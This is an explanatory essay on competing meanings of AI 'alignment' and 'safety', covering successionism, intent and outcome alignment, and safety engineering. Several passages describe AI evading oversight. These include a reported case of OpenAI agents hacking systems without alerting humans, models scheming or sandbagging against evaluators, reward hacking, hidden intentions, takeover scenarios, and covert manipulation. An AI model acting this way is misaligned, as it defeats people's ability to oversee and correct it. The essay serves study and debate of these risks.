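# What "Alignment" and "Safety" Mean in AI: Human Values, Posthuman Futures and the Dispute over the Goal

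## The two words and the people who use them

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system conform to its users' instructions, their intentions or interests, or human values at large. AI safety is the wider work of preventing harms from AI, which range from faulty products to human extinction. Researchers, companies, governments and donors all use both terms, but they disagree about what would count as success. The disagreement is partly technical, but more of it concerns what a good future would contain and whether it needs to include humans at all.

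In an imaginary case, engineers build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It never uses force against anyone. It is wiser than its makers and, if the word applies to a machine, happier. People live comfortably under it and, for reasons of their own, have fewer children in each generation. After some centuries the last human dies of old age, and the machines carry on with science, art and whatever else they have come to care about.

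The physicist Max Tegmark included a version of this story, called "Descendants", in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. As *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it, the AIs replace humanity but allow it "a graceful exit", and people see them much as parents see a child who is cleverer than they are. Humans also disappear in Tegmark's "Conquerors" scenario, but there an AI decides that they are a threat or a nuisance and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. The blogger Scott Alexander tells a looser version of the story in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember their forebears fondly, while ordinary humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they came to prefer sexbots to one another.

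Some eminent people would see little to regret here. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," the computer scientist Richard Sutton told the reporter for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He cares that understanding and consciousness go on, with or without "meat humans". On the economist Robin Hanson's view, the last human death in the story marks a change of generation. He argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are humanity's descendants in the literal, Darwinian sense, since they inherit its culture and behaviour, though none of its DNA.

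Others would call it a catastrophe, and would say it happened long before the last person died. The first principle of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is "Humanity must remain in control," and its signers want people to keep the authority and the capacity to override AI systems. By that standard, the catastrophe happened when people could no longer overrule the AI, even if it treated them kindly afterwards. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting a researcher at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently and considers this much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even such hopeful visions leave little room for human self-determination.

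Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, objects on different grounds, namely that the attempt is a gamble. When Jacobin asked him about Sutton and about Google's co-founder Larry Page, who holds similar views, Bengio said that they were "playing dice with humanity's future". His objection applies fully to anyone who wants to build a successor today, but it leaves open what to think of the imaginary case in which the successor has already turned out well.

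Whether the machine was aligned depends on what the speaker means by the word. If it means that an AI tries to do what its operators want, and they asked for comfort and freedom and got both, then the machine was aligned until the last operator died. If it means that an AI shares human values, the answer depends on whether the survival of the species is one of those values, and people differ on that. If it means only that an AI brings about good results, the answer depends on whether a happy universe without humans is a good result. Someone can also approve of the ending without calling the machine aligned. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* summarises the AI researcher Paul Christiano as allowing that an unaligned AI might make a good successor, though Christiano would still prefer an aligned one. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of the story and disagree about whether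 the machine was aligned, without either being wrong about the machine.

"Existential risk" has a similar gap. The term covers any risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. Humans plainly go extinct in the story, but whether most of the future's value is lost depends on how much the machines' lives are worth.

### Successors, human and otherwise

The heirs in the story are machines built from scratch, but they could instead be people, or former people. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change and extend human nature, for example by living far longer, thinking faster, or copying their minds into computers, which transhumanists call uploading. A posthuman is a being that humans made or that descends from them, but so changed that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already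 Begun* uses the phrase "digital posthumans" for uploaded minds, which would have no bodies, would never age, and could pass memories directly to one another.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote about this choice of successors in a 2017 blog post. He said humanity could serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.) Altman has since changed his tone, writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

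The philosopher Émile Torres, a hostile critic of all these ideas, thinks the difference between the two kinds of heir explains many quarrels in Silicon Valley. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many technologists who reject replacement by newly built machines still want posthumans to take over, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Torres calls both camps "pro-extinctionist". That label is unfair to anyone who wants changed and unchanged people to live side by side, though Torres considers this outcome implausible because posthumans would have no use for the rest of us. The distinction between the camps is still sound, because a person may mourn humanity's replacement by robots but welcome its gradual conversion into software, even if both leave no *Homo sapiens* alive.

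The story also depends on the words "happier" and "wiser". In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes the worst future as one in which highly intelligent AI with no consciousness replaces humanity. That could be the same story except that the machines are not conscious, and an outside observer might not be able to tell the two apart. Alexander shares the worry and adds that the successors should be distinct individuals, should care about things like art and philosophy, and above all should not take over by force. Alexander points out that people would fight an advanced alien fleet that came to kill everyone for Earth's resources, however conscious and cultured the aliens were.

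### Does intelligence bring good values with it?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as if intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph and every point on it were a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be superhuman at these and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely each one is. It also doesn't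 require morality to be a matter of taste. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

If the thesis is right, the wisdom in the story does not come with intelligence, and someone had to add it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws a useful distinction between an intelligent system, which accepts a goal and pursues it well, and a wise one, which also asks whether the goal is worth pursuing. The thesis alone does not establish that superintelligence would be deadly. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lays out, the usual argument also requires the premises that agents with most final goals would tend to seek power and that a superhuman agent seeking power would endanger humanity.

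In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that the thesis applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from an enormous body of human writing. People mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, so a model learns values along with facts. If someone asks it to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because its training makes that idea extremely improbable as a next step. Heylighen also argues more generally that an agent with one fixed goal, and no other values to narrow its search, would face more possible plans than any physical computer could examine.

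The point about training fairly corrects the picture of an artificial mind drawn from anywhere on Bostrom's graph, since developers train their models on human texts, but it is weaker as reassurance. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its own agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human, according to NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions. A model can evidently absorb a lot of human morality and still behave badly. The general argument rules out an agent that always finds the best plan, but a dangerous agent needs only a plan that works, and common sense may help it find one for a bad goal as well as a good one.

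Someone who rejects the thesis outright can expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to turn out well, and so can expect roughly the peaceful story if people stand aside. Someone who accepts it expects good successors only where people have worked to make them good, which is Alexander's conclusion. But the thesis bears only on how likely the story is, not on whether its ending is a happy one. A signer of the declaration could grant that the machine is morally good and still want humans to control it.

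### The groups

Researchers concerned with existential risk fear that AI more capable than people will escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. NPR calls these researchers "safetyists", and their opponents call them "doomers". The best known include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. AI ethics researchers, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, study harm that AI already does, such as through biased hiring software and mass surveillance. Some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

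Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do this. Their funders, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pay for much of the research on it.

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, for the sake of medicine, wealth and, in many cases, American primacy over China. Their movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began in 2022 among anonymous accounts on X as a parody of effective altruism, according to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*. It has since gained rich allies such as the investor Marc Andreessen.

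Successionists hold that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of life. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor". Many successionists think it is wrong even to try to align such a being with human values. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who believes that successionists are few but hold "stations of great influence".

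The pro-human coalition, organised by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark heads, wants AI to remain a tool under human control. The coalition's declaration has signatures from 313 organisations and about 900 people, including Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

These groups are loose, and people often belong to more than one. Journalists disagree on how to label even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. NPR lists him as an effective altruist, Xataka describes him as a founder of the "rationalists", a community devoted to clearer thinking, and The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* calls him a doomer. Bengio belongs with the existential-risk researchers, but Bannon, a fellow signer, told a pro-human rally in September 2026 that "we're not doomers", according to NPR's *Bernie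 Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). On its website, e/acc professed "no affinity for biological humans", which is close to successionism, but many accelerationists talk only about cures and jobs.

Individuals also change their views. At a birthday party in 2015, Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk answered that he was pro-human. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacing humans. The post does not go quite that far, but the metaphor suggests it, because a bootloader is no longer needed once the main system is running.

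### Four questions

Membership in a group is thus a poor guide to what a speaker means by "aligned". It is more useful to ask for the parts of the claim that the word leaves out:

1. What is aligned? It might be a single model, a company's product, or a whole civilisation of machines.
2. To what is it aligned? The candidates include instructions, intentions, interests and values.
3. Whose values count? They might be the operator's, those of everyone now alive, or those of future beings, perhaps including the machines.
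4. Who or what must survive for the result to be good?

Sutton and the signers of the declaration disagree most about the fourth question. Sutton thinks that understanding and consciousness must last, but that the species that first had them need not. The signers want human beings to last and to stay in charge.

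## What "alignment" asks of a machine

Before the problem was called "alignment", Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Such an AI had to behave in a way a person would roughly call friendly, whether or not it had anything like human friendship instincts. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars down whichever side of the road in fact causes fewer accidents, and a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. The book's publisher later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

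In 2014 MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, both wanted to replace Bostrom's phrase "the control problem", which neither liked, according to Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger says Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation. That November, Russell warned that a machine's utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, might not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He gave a mathematical reason to worry about even small omissions. If the formula leaves out some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push those to extremes, and one of them may be something people care about. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine of ideas, Russell added that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share much of the human value system, and suggested that machines might learn it by watching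 how people behave.

This is value alignment, a term whose origin is disputed. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". Russell has reportedly denied this, and Shapiro and Shachter used "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper.

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), posted on 23 December, announced a paper on "alignment", then a new term. In that paper, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". So the machine's goals have to be good, and it has to stick to them in situations that nobody foresaw.

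Their example of the second difficulty is a program that searched for circuit designs by imitating evolution. Its makers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the program turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. Even a goal as plain as "make diamond" is also hard to state precisely, because the machine has to find diamond in its own model of the world, which may not be described in terms of atoms.

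The paper's title refers to human interests, but a later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, suggests in a footnote that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording. Its writers did not want to benefit humans at the expense of sentient animals, or of sentient machines if anyone builds them.

### Operators and strawberries

Two years later, MIRI's goal was narrower. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to keep the behaviour of learning systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". In their example, a research team asks a system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might welcome a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not one to multiply robotic laboratories that would do great damage to the biosphere.

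The operators in this example are decent people who care about the biosphere, so serving them comes close to serving everyone. Taylor and colleagues also wanted future systems to follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large". The change since 2014 is therefore smaller than it looks. But the short phrase omits that condition, so it applies equally to an operator who doesn't care about the biosphere.

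Bensinger attributes the change to the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. MIRI came to believe that capable AI was coming quickly and would be much harder to understand and steer than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. MIRI's long-term hope was an AI guided by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, but this now looked unrealistic for a first attempt. The urgent job was to get one AI to do the minimum needed to stop other AIs from destroying the world soon afterwards, which MIRI called a "pivotal act". In practice, Bensinger says, "aligned" came to mean something like "aimable".

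MIRI deliberately chose a test case for this that can be judged without settling a moral question. The task is to use an AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, without causing anything weird or disruptive. But the AI would need a command of biology far beyond any human's, and its makers would have to give it one quite specific aim. It would also have to leave the rest of the world alone, even if taking over every laboratory on Earth might make success a little more certain.

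An AI that passes this test could also do terrible things for whoever controls it. One critic told Bensinger that a machine able to end a period of danger by a few decisive acts was a superintelligent weapon. Bensinger answered that the acts he usually had in mind involved no force, such as using AI to copy human minds into computers so that the copies could work on the harder problem, and that he now prefers international agreements to ban dangerous technology. He also reports a concern that if "alignment" comes to mean only "does what its owner wants", young idealists might conclude that alignment research is for people who want to make AI useful to the powerful, and go elsewhere. He proposed admitting that the word is ambiguous and can mean getting an AI to try to be helpful, getting it to carry out a few very hard tasks safely, or getting it to work out how to make the whole future good.

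Bensinger asked readers to treat this history with caution. He had written it after a brief talk with Yudkowsky. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda, skimmed it and said it didn't quite match his recollections or divide the subject as he would, though it might be better than nothing. The published agendas confirm that the wording changed, but the reasons given for the change depend on Bensinger's account.

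### Apples and oranges

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defined alignment entirely in terms of the operator's wishes. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is intent alignment, and the important word is "trying". Christiano has in mind something like a human assistant doing their honest best.

Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned, and uses a distinction from philosophy to explain why. Read *de dicto* (Latin for "about what is said"), "A is trying to do what H wants" means that A aims to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. Read *de re* ("about the thing"), it means that A is trying to get the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. Only the *de dicto* reading is true of A, but Christiano's definition requires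 no more than that.

An aligned AI can therefore misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI by mistake. It should ask H about the fruit if the choice matters enough to justify the interruption, but it may misjudge that too. Learning more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Christiano draws the line here because working out what people want, or what is right, seems less urgent to him than giving a machine the right motive, and likely to need quite different techniques. He doesn't insist on the word "alignment", which he once used for the problem of building AI that shares human values. He only wants some name for the narrower problem.

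Christiano rightly calls the definition "extremely imprecise". Nobody knows exactly what it means for an AI system to try to do something. We can't simply say that it tries to do whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Christiano finds "what H wants" even harder to define.

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, pointed out a different ambiguity. An AI might try to do what H wants because it shares H's values, or because H pays it. Barnett imagines someone hiring an AI that cares only about paperclips. The AI does the job well and spends its wages on paperclips, so both sides gain. If this kind of cooperation is enough, people and AIs need contracts, courts and property far more than they need common goals. If the AI has to share human values, the problem may be much harder, since a very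 powerful agent that strongly pursues slightly wrong values could produce results far from anything people wanted.

Barnett thinks cooperation could do much to keep the peace between humans and AIs. In Barnett's view, a violent takeover is risky even for strong AIs, because plots can fail and allies can reveal them, and war usually destroys resources that trade would preserve. AIs will also become obsolete one day, so they have a reason to uphold a rule against robbing the old and weak, and humans could meanwhile live off their capital. Yudkowsky and many other pessimists reply that AIs far above the human level would have no more need to trade with people than people have to trade with ants. The incentives Barnett describes apply only while others can punish an AI, or while it expects to need the same protection one day. An AI or group of AIs that got far enough ahead would lose much of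 its motive to keep the peace, and this is the situation the pessimists worry about.

Another possibility is an AI whose only goal is to follow its operator's instructions. Its makers would not need to describe human values perfectly, because the operator could tell it to explain itself or to shut down for repairs. But selfish and fallible people would remain in charge of something immensely powerful.

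### Good results, by whatever means

Yudkowsky uses "alignment" to mean outcome alignment, the problem of building advanced AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". "Good" is a placeholder whose meaning is still debated. Getting the AI to share human preferences is the main part of the problem but not all of it. Yudkowsky compares the AI to a rocket that somebody has to point in a particular direction, and prefers "alignment" to "safety" because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down.

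An AI can have outcome alignment without intent alignment, and vice versa. An AI that hates its operators, but is confined to a secure box where it can only design useful medicines, produces good results with bad motives. It is not aligned under Christiano's definition, and he explicitly describes the box as a way of coping with misalignment. A devoted assistant that builds a dangerous successor by mistake is aligned under his definition but not under Yudkowsky's, because the outcome is disastrous. According to Bensinger, MIRI wanted the broad meaning so that researchers would not neglect a useful tool because it fell outside the definition. Yudkowsky did not expect every such tool to work, however, and the 2001 book already treated it as prudent to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an advanced AI.

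The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also leaves motives out of the definition, but requires less than a good future. His first condition, "safety", means avoiding a loss of control in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet while humans are sidelined or dead. His second, "benefits", means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases. People have solved the problem if they achieve both, build superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main abilities. They can also avoid the problem by building no such agents, or handle it by building them but using them only for a few tasks or under tight restrictions.

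A solution under this definition does not guarantee a good outcome. "Benefits" requires only that some humans could use the AI well if they chose, so a totalitarian regime that mostly uses it for bad purposes can still meet the definition. The solution may also come too late to stop someone else's rogue AI. Carlsmith accepts these limits because the aim is safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next.

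Carlsmith therefore does not require "complete alignment", in which an AI shares exactly the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. The traditional argument for requiring it is that nobody could contain or later correct a superintelligence, so any error in its long-term goals, taken to an extreme, would leave the future nearly worthless. Carlsmith doubts several steps of this argument, because people may be able to limit what the AI can do, keep the ability to shut it down, and give it rules such as "don't lie" that restrain how hard it pursues its goals.

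One reader objected that an AI which behaves well only under intense and exploitative control should not count as aligned. Carlsmith deliberately left the AI's motives open, but he shares some of the unease. If such AIs are moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake), then much of alignment research consists of "cages and chains".

### What the chatbot makers did with the word

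GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, made alignment a commercial problem. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. David Krueger recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that users had to prompt it indirectly. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of fruits with their French names and stop after "apple", and GPT-3 would probably supply "pomme". The model could already translate, but it needed further training to respond to a plain request.

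OpenAI described that training in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, quote the paper's statement that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text and so "are not aligned with their users". In this use of the word, a wrong answer counts as misalignment even if the model only lacked the knowledge, so Christiano's apple-buyer would count as misaligned. Krueger objects that getting a model to do what people want is different from getting it to want to, since it can fail just because it doesn't know how.

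Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals of alignment by what has to be aligned, and with what. Under "task reliability", a system's measurable behaviour has to match what its developers intend, and anything short of the most competent possible output is a failure. Under "social judiciousness", a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends, such as discrimination or polarisation, in the setting where people use it. "Takeover avoidance" concerns a future AI that pursues harmful goals and hides them until humans can no longer interfere.

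Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one ideal can set back another. Their main example is hallucination, a language model's tendency to state falsehoods as if they were facts. People worried about misinformation want less of it, but those worried about takeover may object because reducing it makes models more competent in general. A model with a better grasp of the facts may also understand its own situation better, which would make it better at scheming against its overseers or at "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly in a test of its abilities. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how often it operates, and the paper lists this among the questions for future research.

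Jha and colleagues' other cases show how an improvement in one respect can bring a problem in another. They use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which in 2025 showed higher hallucination rates than the company's earlier GPT-4.5, to illustrate how a model can gain a wanted ability and an unwanted habit together. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable may teach it to hide its intentions. Making a chatbot flatter its users less may mean making it more ready to contradict them, which will worry anyone who fears that AI companies are gaining too much influence over what people believe.

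Jha and colleagues answer three objections, with mixed success. One is that a single broad concept of alignment covers all these concerns. They reply that no single ideal can unify conflicting aims. That doesn't follow, because a good car is both light and strong, and engineers trade one against the other without concluding that "good car" has two meanings. Another objection is that the disagreement is only about values. They reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers with other priorities must find one implausible. But a researcher can think a takeover possible and still put present injustice first, and successionists might welcome some kinds of takeover.

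Jha and colleagues have a stronger answer to the objection that the ideals seldom conflict in practice. They grant that some work serves all of them, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. But outside testing, which everyone favours in principle, can miss what matters most to the person who ordered it. For example, an audit for demographic bias will not reveal whether a model can copy itself to other computers. They also point out that the EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without separating the ideals, so officials have no clear basis for choosing the right test. In this case the ideals compete for attention and money, but pursuing one need not damage the other.

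The last objection is that a claim about what researchers are doing needs data. Jha and colleagues answer that a survey can't measure conflicts between concepts that nobody has yet distinguished. They cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite work from their own field. That establishes that there are two communities, but not whether their aims conflict. The reply is fair, though it leaves open how common the conflicts are.

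### Krueger's complaint

Krueger, who has worked for years on preventing AI from destroying humanity, calls "alignment" a dangerous word because the confusions around it all make the situation look better than it is. The worst may be over what he calls assurance, the problem of telling whether an AI is trustworthy. Developers train an AI by trial and error, as an owner trains a dog with treats, instead of writing its goals into it, and they can't easily find out what goals it has learned. Krueger argues that when a company says its model is aligned, it means that the model seems to the company to be aligned.

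Alignment is also a matter of degree, although the word suggests that a system is either aligned or not. All present AIs misbehave sometimes, so for Krueger the question is how aligned is aligned enough, and nobody knows. The answer must depend on the job. A translation app needs only to translate when asked. An agent given "the keys to the kingdom" might never give them back, and even a small difference between its values and people's could matter.

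Success with current models may not carry over to superintelligence either. A cleverer AI could fool its testers, and if AI systems design their own successors, those may work quite differently from anything people know how to align. Even perfect alignment would leave open whose aims the AI serves. Krueger and his co-authors have argued elsewhere that AIs might end up aligned with institutions such as companies, whose fundamental aim is profit, not people's welfare.

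These are good reasons to distrust the word "alignment" when it is used without qualification, but confusion about its meaning can also make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose one researcher reports progress in getting models to follow instructions, and another replies that nobody knows how to give a machine perfect human values. Both may be right, and the reply does not show that the progress is worthless.

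### Two machines, judged by each definition

Suppose a video company asks an AI assistant to raise watch time, the hours people spend on its service. The assistant breaks no rules and deceives nobody at the company. It learns which videos keep people up at night, and watch time rises. The company is delighted, but many viewers wish they had gone to bed. The table compares this assistant with the peaceful successor from the opening.

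| Definition | Watch-time assistant | Peaceful successor |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky defined it in 2001 | Fails, because it harms viewers | Unclear: it harmed no one, but no humans are left to benefit |
| Russell's value alignment | Fails: its objective leaves out much that viewers value | Depends on whether human values include the survival of the species |
| Beneficial goals, as in Soares and Fallenstein | Fails, and is probably not smarter than humans anyway | Doubtful if only human interests count, easier to pass if all sentient beings count |
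| Operators' interests, as in Taylor and colleagues | Passes, unless angry viewers leave | Passes while there are operators |
| Christiano's intent alignment | Passes | Passes while there are operators, if it was trying to do what they wanted |
| Barnett's cooperation | Passes | Passes, if both sides gained from the arrangement |
| Barnett's shared values | Unclear: it may only be following orders | Depends on what its operators valued |
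| The strawberry standard | Fails on side effects | Fails: the end of humanity is a very large side effect |
| Yudkowsky's outcome alignment | Fails, if the lost sleep outweighs the pleasure | Depends on whether a happy universe without humans is good |
| Task reliability, in Jha and colleagues | Passes | Passes, if people got what they asked for |
| Social judiciousness, in the same paper | Fails | Depends on whether a dwindling population is an undesirable trend |
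| Takeover avoidance, in the same paper | Passes: it seeks no power | Passes, if people gave up power freely |
| Carlsmith's safety and benefits | No loss of control, but no superintelligence either | Passes, if people gave up power freely and could use its help |

The assistant is the easier case. It passes definitions that consider only the operator and mostly fails those that also consider the viewers. Jha and colleagues discuss recommendation systems like this, which do what their designers wanted but still spread addiction or polarisation. Read literally, their formal definition of takeover avoidance would also rule out the assistant, since it covers any model that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". They clearly have future superintelligences in mind, but the wording shows how easily a definition written to address one concern can cover another.

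Few of the definitions settle the successor's case. Carlsmith's gives the clearest answer, because it does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AIs as a loss of control. Carlsmith adds that such a transfer could still be bad, but thinks that discussions of alignment have traditionally focused too much on preventing bad outcomes of that kind. Signers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration are very unlikely to agree, because they want humanity to stay in control.

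Carlsmith considers a transfer voluntary only if the AIs did not manipulate or coerce anyone into it. In the opening story, people had fewer children "for reasons of their own". A superintelligence that understood them as well as the assistant understands its viewers could have gradually given them those reasons, and the story would look the same from outside. Carlsmith concedes that the line between manipulation and persuasion is hard to draw and hopes that preventing the flagrant cases will help a great deal, but this case would not be flagrant.

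## How researchers, governments and funders use the word "safety"

People in AI use "safety" as loosely as "alignment", though it sounds like a plainer word. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger reports that a researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. People in AI safety would like to be friends with both AI ethics researchers and accelerationists, but each group mistakes them for members of the other.

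### How the word grew

According to Krueger, people who feared that AI might destroy humanity adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their fear respectable by grouping it with ordinary reliability problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists the 2016 paper's five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift.

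A cleaning robot could run into all five problems. It might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only dust (a side effect). If it earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt, it might cover the camera (reward hacking). Its owner can't watch it all day, so it has to learn good habits from occasional checks (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of cleaning but never try a wet mop on a power socket (safe exploration). If it trained in offices, it has to cope when someone moves it to a factory (distributional shift).

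People can want a robot that avoids breaking a vase without believing in superintelligence. But the same problems also have versions with much higher stakes. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a machine far cleverer than its supervisors. A student could work on these problems for years without deciding which version mattered more, and that probably helped the field to recruit.

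The drawback was that people could no longer tell from the term "AI safety" whether a speaker was worried about extinction, so some who were began to say "existential safety". Krueger saw the difference when he helped set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute as one of its research directors. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, described his own field as AI safety but not existential safety.

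People had earlier distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety. Krueger dislikes those terms because they implied that any danger to humanity was far off. They also grouped research on fairness with research on car crashes, although the two fields were almost unrelated.

Others switched to "alignment", meaning the problem of keeping a superintelligence from going rogue and killing everyone. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the popular name for technical work on existential risk, and was the more specific term. Since then, "AI safety" has again become shorthand for preventing extinction, though it still covers more, and "alignment" has become the chatbot makers' word for training a model to do what users ask.

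That goes some way towards explaining the researcher who does alignment but not safety. The rest is politics. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" in order to dismiss fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Early safety work on language models made this easier, because much of it went into reducing racial and gender bias. (Later studies, he adds, found that the models were biased against conservatives, so both parties now have a reason to care about bias.)

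This is one participant's memory, and the motive he gives for the broadening in 2015 is his own interpretation. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), writing from outside the existential-risk community, give a compatible account in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They say that talk of AI safety in the mid-2000s was mostly about superintelligence, and that the term widened as AI spread and people noticed more ways for it to do harm. Their explanation doesn't require anyone to have broadened the term strategically, but both explanations could be true.

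### Aligned and still unsafe

Engineers who build aircraft controls and railway signals had a settled meaning for "safety" long before AI researchers borrowed the word. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, defines it as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, usually to protect lives, the natural environment or property. A requirement, by contrast, is something the system has to do to satisfy the people who want it. Khlaaf argues that value alignment is a kind of requirement because it concerns what people want, so it is neither the same thing as safety nor a branch of it.

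Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car gets into the proper lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that forces a motorcyclist to brake harder than this may still reach its lane in time and satisfy its passenger, but it has broken the safety requirement.

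Engineers find rules like the one about the motorcyclist by listing hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm, and then estimating how severe and how likely the harm is. Careful questioning of the passenger would not have produced that rule. Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model whose biased text hurts some groups more than others. The severity is "critical", because the text might incite violence or lead to serious errors about many people, and the likelihood is between one in a thousand and one in ten.

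Such estimates depend on where and how people will use the system. Makers of self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car should work. A general chatbot has no such limits, because people use it for homework, medical questions, legal letters and almost anything else. Khlaaf concludes that nobody can assess the safety of such a model in general, and proposes defining a domain for each application and assessing the model within that domain.

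The objection is strongest against definitions that consider only the operator. The video company's assistant, which raised watch time by keeping viewers awake, was aligned by such a definition and still did harm. The objection has less force against Yudkowsky's outcome alignment, because running a harmful system is not a good idea and so the system would not count as aligned. Khlaaf replies that even a system with well-meant specifications needs a separate risk assessment, because complex systems can meet their specifications and still do damage that nobody foresaw.

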